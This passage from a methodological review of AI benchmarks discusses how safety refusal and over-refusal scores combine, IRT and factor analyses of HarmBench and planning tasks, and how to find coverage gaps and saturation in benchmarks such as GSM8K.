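It also makes an average of safety scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 70% of the harmful requests on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and answers 80% of the harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard. Its average is 73%. If its developer makes it more cautious, so that it refuses 90% of the harmful requests but answers only 50% of the harmless ones, its average rises to 77%, because two of the three benchmarks count refusals as correct. An evaluator may consider that a good trade, but should make the decision explicitly.

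Short tests work better when a high score means the same thing on every benchmark being averaged. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 adaptively chosen items to reproduce the ranking of models by their average score on those three benchmarks. The short test's ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking for the plain average, and 0.96 when they first reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks measured strictness. For the average of all eight benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench-Hard helped more than switching from random items to items chosen by any of their methods.

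They also built a fixed 25-item test for each factor, using 75 of the roughly 5,000 available items. On models left out of the calibration, these tests had smaller errors than randomly chosen items, by about 24% for refusal strictness but only 3% for contextual harm. Ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on three of the refusal benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

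### "Harmful refusal" in HarmBench

A single benchmark can also combine several attributes. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examines HarmBench within HELM Safety, a public set of safety results. Four HELM Safety datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but models passed 92% to 94% of the items on three. Only the fourth, HarmBench, separated the 81 models, with an average pass rate of 67% on 398 items.

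HarmBench has direct harmful requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers fitted some IRT models with a single proficiency and others with a separate proficiency for each of these three kinds of request. They hid a fifth of the answers to test how well the models predicted them. The best model with one proficiency gave the hidden answers a typical probability of 72%. With three proficiencies, this rose to 77%, with an improvement in all five random splits of the data.

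The copyright items explain much of the difference. Whether a model can reproduce a song's lyrics depends on what it memorised, regardless of how it responds to harmful requests. Proficiency on copyright items correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with proficiency on the other two types of item, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. Without the copyright items, separating direct requests from scenarios raised the typical probability only from 75% to 76%. The gain was consistent, but the researchers rightly say that it doesn't establish two distinct constructs. It would be reasonable to report copyright separately and keep one score for the rest, at least for a rough comparison.

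Scoring the three kinds separately also removed most of the DIF between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. However, that DIF could have disappeared because the separate scores captured real differences between the developers, for instance if one trains its models more strictly on copyright.

### Two planning abilities

When a model does well on some planning tasks and badly on others, the second group may be harder, or it may require a different ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with 11 open-weight models and 1,040 items from ACPBench Hard. Each item describes a situation and a set of permitted actions, and the model must determine, for instance, which actions are possible now or whether a certain state can ever occur. The models answered directly, with written reasoning, or with files for keeping notes, and the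 study counted each combination of model and condition as a separate test taker.

Huang and colleagues concluded that there are two abilities, and that a model needs both:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₂ − b₂)))

If the first factor in the product is 0.9 and the second is 0.2, the chance of a right answer is 18%. The first ability, θ₁, is operational reasoning, which covers possible actions and their immediate results. The second, θ₂, is structural enumeration, which covers what can happen over many steps. Larger models and written reasoning improved θ₁ but hardly improved θ₂.

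The statistical case for two abilities is weaker than it looks. The two-ability model predicted hidden answers better and had a better AIC, a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. But BIC, another such measure, has a penalty that grows with the number of observations, and the published values imply only nine observations. With ten or more, the single-ability model would have the better BIC.

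Huang and colleagues also argue that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other, because a statistical model that adds the two abilities fit little better than one with a single ability. However, their additive model gives both abilities a weight of 1 on every item, so its predictions depend only on their sum. This makes it equivalent to the one-ability model, and it could not have fit much better. A fair comparison would use an additive model that gives each item its own weights for the two abilities.

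They also gave one model the complete list of reachable states when asking it whether a state can be reached. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 70%, while irrelevant text of the same length had no effect. This supports their account, but the same kind of help hardly changed accuracy on the other two structural tasks, which went from 54% to 52% on one and from 7% to 10% on the other.

The study gives clearer evidence about answer formats. The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of task when models had to produce the answer, choose it from a list, or answer yes or no.

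| Task | Produce | Choose | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next state | 46% | 83% | 85% |
| Check a plan | 46% | 49% | 71% |
| Decide whether a state can be reached | 29% | 72% | 75% |
| Find facts that every plan must make true | 25% | 77% | 77% |
| Find the possible actions | 16% | 79% | 82% |
| Decide whether an action can ever become possible | 3% | 66% | 63% |

Guessing explains some of the gap, since random answers get half of the yes-or-no questions right on average. But the order of difficulty also changes. Finding the possible actions is the second-hardest task when models have to produce the answer and the second-easiest when the question is yes or no. A planning benchmark with only yes-or-no questions would miss this weakness, which matters for agents that have to make their own plans.

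### Model size and the general factor

Most capability benchmarks correlate positively, so factor analysis often finds one dominant factor. Kearns describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who tried to sort the results of 591 models into abilities from a theory of human intelligence. They could not get an acceptable fit and instead found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance. Such a factor could reflect general intelligence, or the correlations could have another cause.

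Suppose reasoning and knowledge are unrelated among models of the same size, and size accounts for half of the variance in each. Their correlation across all models would be 0.5. In a sample with three times the variance in size, the correlation would be 0.75. Neither figure would show that reasoning and knowledge are one ability. More computing power and better training data could have a similar effect, because developers who have them tend to improve all abilities at once.

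Kearns proposed a structured capabilities model that makes size part of the explanation:

capability = weight × ln(number of parameters) + remainder

score = loading × capability + error

Size influences the capabilities, as in the scaling laws that AI researchers use to predict performance, and each benchmark has its own error, as in factor analysis. Kearns also transformed the scores to follow the S-shaped curve of the three-parameter IRT model, first with the logarithm of size in place of θ and later with the estimated capabilities. Kearns used the results of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language problems.

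In ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. This change seems to come from transforming the scores, although Kearns attributes it to separating size from capability. With transformed scores and no information about size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The general factor in the original analysis may therefore have come partly from fitting straight lines to curved relationships.

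Kearns's simpler analysis gives better evidence about the effect of model size. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after subtracting the score predicted from each model's size, so size explains some of the overlap between tasks but not most of it. The rest could reflect a general ability, or training data, computing power and other advantages that the number of parameters doesn't capture.

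The structured model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method that compresses the scores without allowing for error in each benchmark, and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one of the 19 tasks. The structured model is promising for studying what size explains about benchmark scores, but there is little evidence so far that it predicts them better than the compression method.

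### Composites and the choice of models

Weak correlations among a benchmark's items are a problem only if the items are meant to reflect one underlying attribute. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, which need not correlate with one another. The total is useful because each sign matters to the baby's condition.

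Some safety constructs may be composites of this kind. A privacy score could combine whether a model reveals memorised email addresses with whether it can identify which information people consider sensitive. A developer can fix one of these problems without improving the other, so the two may correlate only weakly. Ordinary item analysis, which deletes items that correlate poorly with the total, could then drop an important risk from the score.

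Developers could excuse any incoherent benchmark by calling its construct a composite after seeing the correlations between its parts. They should say in advance that the construct is a composite, explain why each part belongs and justify the weights. They should also report a score for each part, since two models with the same total may need quite different fixes.

The choice of models affects all of these results. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the models of known size ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Such a wide range tends to raise the correlations between capability benchmarks, so reasoning and knowledge might be easier to tell apart among models of similar strength. A buyer choosing between two leading models could therefore still learn something from separate scores. The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal was also weaker among the newer models (a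 correlation of −0.30) than among the older ones (−0.51), perhaps because developers have become better at training models to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

Repeating these analyses on models of similar strength would be informative but difficult. Leading models differ less in their scores, so random error would account for a larger share of the variation, and there may be too few from separate developers for a stable factor analysis. A training experiment might be more informative. If extra training on facts raised a model's "reasoning" score as much as its "knowledge" score, that would be stronger evidence that the labels are wrong than a correlation between the scores of finished models.

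## What benchmarks cover and what they leave out

A mathematics benchmark can rank models consistently even if it contains no geometry. Researchers can find gaps like this by comparing the items with a curriculum, comparing the items' difficulty with the models' proficiency, or rating which skills each item demands.

### Comparing the items with a curriculum

An evaluator can also use a blueprint to check a finished benchmark, by sorting the items into the blueprint's cells and looking for empty ones. The eighth-grade mathematics test in TIMSS 2011 covered four content areas and three kinds of thinking, which makes 12 cells. If Fang and colleagues are right about what GSM8K leaves out, it has no items in the six cells for geometry and data. Those areas carry 40% of the points in the current TIMSS blueprint, and a GSM8K score would give no direct evidence about them.

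That comparison is a little harsh, because GSM8K's problems are mostly easier than eighth-grade work. In *MathFish*, Lucy, August and colleagues (2024) compared GSM8K's test problems with the Common Core, the curriculum standards that most American states use. They used 385 standards from kindergarten to grade 12, each describing a specific skill, such as solving one- and two-step word problems by adding and subtracting within 100. For each problem, GPT-4 first chose a broad area of mathematics, then a group of related standards within it, and finally individual standards from that group.

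By this count, GSM8K covers 32.2% of all the standards and 56.1% of those up to grade 5. GPT-4 assigned the most common standard, solving multi-step word problems with whole numbers, to about a fifth of the problems. The Common Core puts this skill under "Operations and Algebraic Thinking", so whether GSM8K tests algebra or number depends partly on how skills are labeled.

The 56.1% figure is rough and probably too high, because GPT-4 assigned too many standards and one mistaken label is enough to make a standard look covered. On problems that publishers had already labelled, GPT-4 averaged 3.05 standards per problem, compared with the publishers' 1.66. It chose exactly the right set only 4.8% of the time and at least one right standard about half the time. It was better at identifying broad areas, and 80.5% of its labels fell in the right area. Its labels also partly reflect difficulty,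 since models from three families did worse on GSM8K problems that GPT-4 had matched with higher school grades.

A developer can avoid most of this guesswork by choosing the standards before writing the items. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) describes a benchmark called MathCAMPS, which is built from 44 of the 229 standards up to grade 8, or 19.2%. Users know exactly which standards are missing. But the benchmark only includes standards for which software could generate problems with a text answer, so it probably omits skills such as drawing a figure.

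How much a gap in coverage matters depends on how unevenly models perform across topics. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025), models averaged 84.7% in probability and statistics, 83.9% in the common section, 79.2% in geometry and 77.7% in calculus. Leaving out geometry would raise the simple average of the four areas by less than one point. The effect would be larger for the multimodal models in *We-Math 2.0* (2025), most of which got over half of the algebra problems right but did consistently poorly in geometry.

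### Looking for gaps without a curriculum

For general knowledge or conversation, there is no obvious curriculum to use as a checklist. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, take their list of concepts from a model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They feed the benchmark's items to the model and measure how active each concept is:

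coverage = activity of the concept / average activity of all concepts

A coverage of 2 means the concept is twice as active as the average concept. Across ten benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and BBQ, the researchers found 314 concepts with practically no coverage, about 1% of the concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Several of these concerned law or the model's own instructions. One of the ten best-covered concepts was English Premier League football.

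The football result shows why activity is an imperfect measure of coverage. A word problem about goals scored by Manchester teams could activate the concept without testing knowledge of football. The method also can't detect when a benchmark omits a concept that the model doesn't represent, which could include the subjects the model knows least about. Many of the gaps it does find are harmless, such as the absence of contract law from GSM8K. When the researchers had a language model judge which concepts were relevant to each benchmark, the relevant share of Llama's list ranged from 4.9% to 34.5%. The method is most useful for suggesting topics that a benchmark's author may have forgotten.

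### Where a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark can cover every topic and still have no items hard enough for the best models. Suppose it has 100 items at each of three difficulties, −1, 0 and 1, and all 300 items have a discrimination of 1. The test information gives the standard error of a model's score at each proficiency level. The last column shows the effect of adding 100 items with a difficulty of 4.

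| Proficiency | Percentage correct on the 300 items | Standard error, 300 items | Standard error, 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.61 | 0.21 |

The 300 items easily separate models at 0 and 1, whose difference is more than five times its standard error. Models at 4 and 5 are just as far apart, but their difference is only 1.4 times its standard error because the benchmark is saturated, meaning that strong models all score near the top. With the harder items, this difference would be about 3.6 times its standard error.

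*Lost in Benchmarks?* looked for this problem in 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, with 41,871 items in total. It used a neural network to fit the four-parameter model to 12 models' answers, a method called PSN-IRT. Few items had a difficulty above 1, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had proficiencies well above 3. The paper also calculated how steep each item's curve was at the best model's proficiency. If the curve is almost flat there, a better model would hardly do better on the item. By this measure, GSM8K and ARC Challenge had the least room for improvement, and GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA had the most.

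These results describe models from around 2024 and don't show how much room is left for 2026 models. Twelve models are also very few for estimating four parameters per item. When the researchers re-estimated the parameters from random subsets of the items, the new difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95, but all the answers came from the same 12 models.

The low difficulties may also partly result from the four-parameter model, which allows an item's highest possible success rate to be below 100%. Here are the predicted success rates for two items with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing:

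| Item | Proficiency 0 | Proficiency 3 | Proficiency 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 4, success can reach 100% | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| Difficulty 1, success cannot exceed 30% | 8% | 26% | 30% |

Results from a dozen models with proficiencies up to about 3 are hardly enough to distinguish these items, so the software might give a very hard item a moderate difficulty and a low maximum success rate. GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA had the lowest maximum success rates of the 11 benchmarks, which the researchers attribute to vague or flawed questions. Some of those questions may instead have been too hard for the models tested, in which case the benchmarks had harder items than the estimates suggest.

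### Choosing fewer items

The researchers then tried to rank models with fewer items. They compared the results with a combination of two public rankings based on human preferences. The table shows how well the ranking from each selection of items agreed with this combined ranking, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Items used | Strong and weak models | Strong models only |
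|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 most discriminating | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 400 most informative | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 most informative | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The most discriminating items were much worse than the most informative ones at ranking strong models, whose scores on the discriminating items were almost identical. An item can separate weak models from strong ones very well without helping to rank the strong ones. The full set had a similar weakness, because 58% of its items came from MMLU and HellaSwag, two of the easiest benchmarks for these models.

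The improvement from 0.24 to 0.90 is large, but it depends on very few models. The published values fit ten models in the first column and seven strong models in the second. If so, the 1,000 most informative items ordered 20 of the 21 pairs of strong models as people did, compared with 13 for the full set. With the weak models included, the gain was one pair out of 45. The researchers also chose the items using answers from the models they were ranking, so the items might rank new models less accurately.

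### Rating what each item demands

Two items can belong to the same topic and have the same difficulty but demand different skills. One probability problem may be hard because of its calculations and another because the relevant facts are buried in a long story. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, the study behind the ADeLe method, rated items on 18 scales:

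| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (11 scales) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, social cognition, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences, everyday life |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the item is, how long it takes |

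A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. The 18 scales start at 0, for no demand, and the top rating is "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can solve an item at level 2 and one in 100 an item at level 3, but Zhou and colleagues have not yet checked these proportions with people.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, following written instructions with three examples for each level. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item, and then discussed their larger disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the resulting human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. However, the human raters had all worked on the study, so outsiders might interpret the scales differently.

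The ratings help explain why benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing can give very different scores. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, with 14 billion parameters, got these results on four benchmarks that people describe as tests of reasoning:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Typical items at about level 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning and 0 for abstraction |
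| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning than GPQA, but less scientific knowledge |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but more knowledge of natural and applied sciences |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at about level 4, sometimes 5 |

The model's abilities on the three reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. Its high score on GSM8K therefore shows that it can do fairly easy reasoning, but not where its limits are.

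### Comparing demands with a benchmark's purpose

Zhou and colleagues used two criteria to check whether the benchmarks matched their stated purposes. The benchmark should be sensitive to each skill it claims to measure, with an average rating of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. It should also be specific, with average ratings below 2 for all other demands. None of the 20 benchmarks fully met both criteria. The right-hand column lists the demands to which some of them were sensitive:

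| Benchmark | Stated purpose | Sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge and calculation | Attention |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Knowledge of applied sciences |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information |

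A benchmark can fail these criteria without being faulty. If every item were at level 4 for quantitative reasoning, the standard deviation would be 0 and the benchmark would count as insensitive, but it would still show whether models can work at that level. A benchmark with half its items at level 1 and half at level 3 would just pass. The specificity criterion can also be too strict, because solving an Olympiad problem normally involves identifying the relevant information. The results also depend on how the researchers translated each benchmark's stated purpose into their own scales. They have no scale for reasoning about time, so they judged TimeQA by the quantitative and logical reasoning it demands.

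Some gaps apply to the whole collection. In the preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that most of the benchmarks had ratings of 0 for social cognition and spatial reasoning. They had only about 300 items for estimating models' social cognition, which they take as a sign that AI researchers publish too few good benchmarks in that area. Their own selection rules may have contributed, since they excluded tasks with several valid answers, and many questions about how to treat people have more than one. They also excluded tasks that need images, which may help explain the lack of spatial reasoning.

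Very hard items were also scarce, which affects the ability estimates. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, using only items whose demands on other scales are no higher. To stabilize the curves, they added an artificial point at level 20, where every model is assumed to fail, and gave it half of the total weight. Estimates above 5 therefore depend partly on this assumption. To measure the limits of strong models well, they would need more items that those models fail.

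### Predicting success on new tasks

If the ratings capture what makes items hard, they should predict which new items a model will solve. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 models to make this prediction from the 18 demand ratings and the rating for guessing. Accuracy is again the chance of ranking a solved item above a failed one, so random guessing would score 0.5, as would predicting the model's average success rate for every item.

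The program scored 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the items also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored only 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, compared with four seconds for the simple program once the ratings were available.

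This is good evidence that the ratings contain general information about difficulty. It is weaker evidence for 18 separate abilities, because six of the scales predicted success about as well as all 18. A developer who only wants to know which requests a model will probably fail could use those six. The full set may still be more useful for finding gaps in a benchmark, since a scale can predict success poorly because few items require the ability it covers.

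### When discrimination conflicts with coverage

An IRT analysis cannot reveal these gaps by itself, because it uses only the answers to items already on the test. Suppose Models X and Y both have a proficiency of 1 in algebra, but X's proficiency in geometry is −1 and Y's is 1. On a test with only algebra items, their expected scores are the same, and the one-parameter model could fit their answers perfectly even though geometry is missing. If the test also had geometry items with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, X would get about 27% of them right and Y about 73%. Even a multidimensional model finds only the dimensions that matter for the items in the pool, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

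Using IRT to choose items can also make a gap in coverage worse. For example, consider a 100-item test that covers algebra and geometry. Every item correlates at 0.6 with proficiency in its own area, and the two proficiencies correlate at 0.3. The table shows the discrimination of each kind of item, measured by its correlation with the rest of the test.

| Items on the test | Algebra items | Geometry items |
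|---|---|---|
| 80 algebra, 20 geometry | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 50 algebra, 50 geometry | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 20 algebra, 80 geometry | 0.29 | 0.58 |

The geometry items are equally good in all three tests, but they look poor when most of the other items are about algebra. Keeping only the 50 most discriminating items from the first test would remove all the geometry.

One solution is to set the number of items for each area first, then choose the best items within each area, comparing geometry items, for example, only with other geometry items. Another is to choose items by their demands. *Scales++* (2025) does this, using 16 of the scales from Zhou and colleagues to pick small subsets of benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* does not break down its 1,000 most informative items by subject, so a benchmark author would need to check the items' content before using such a selection to describe what models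 can do.

Zhou and colleagues give another reason to keep items that don't separate today's models. Until 2024, most models answered without writing out their reasoning first, and scales for reasoning might not have distinguished them very well. These scales became more informative once developers trained models to reason at length. If the researchers had dropped the scales earlier, they would have missed this change.

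Items that every model answers correctly cost money to keep and add little precision to a ranking. Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better at mathematics can reasonably leave out percentages if both can calculate them. But a school choosing a model to tutor its pupils needs to know that the model can calculate percentages, so its test should include them even if every candidate gets them right.
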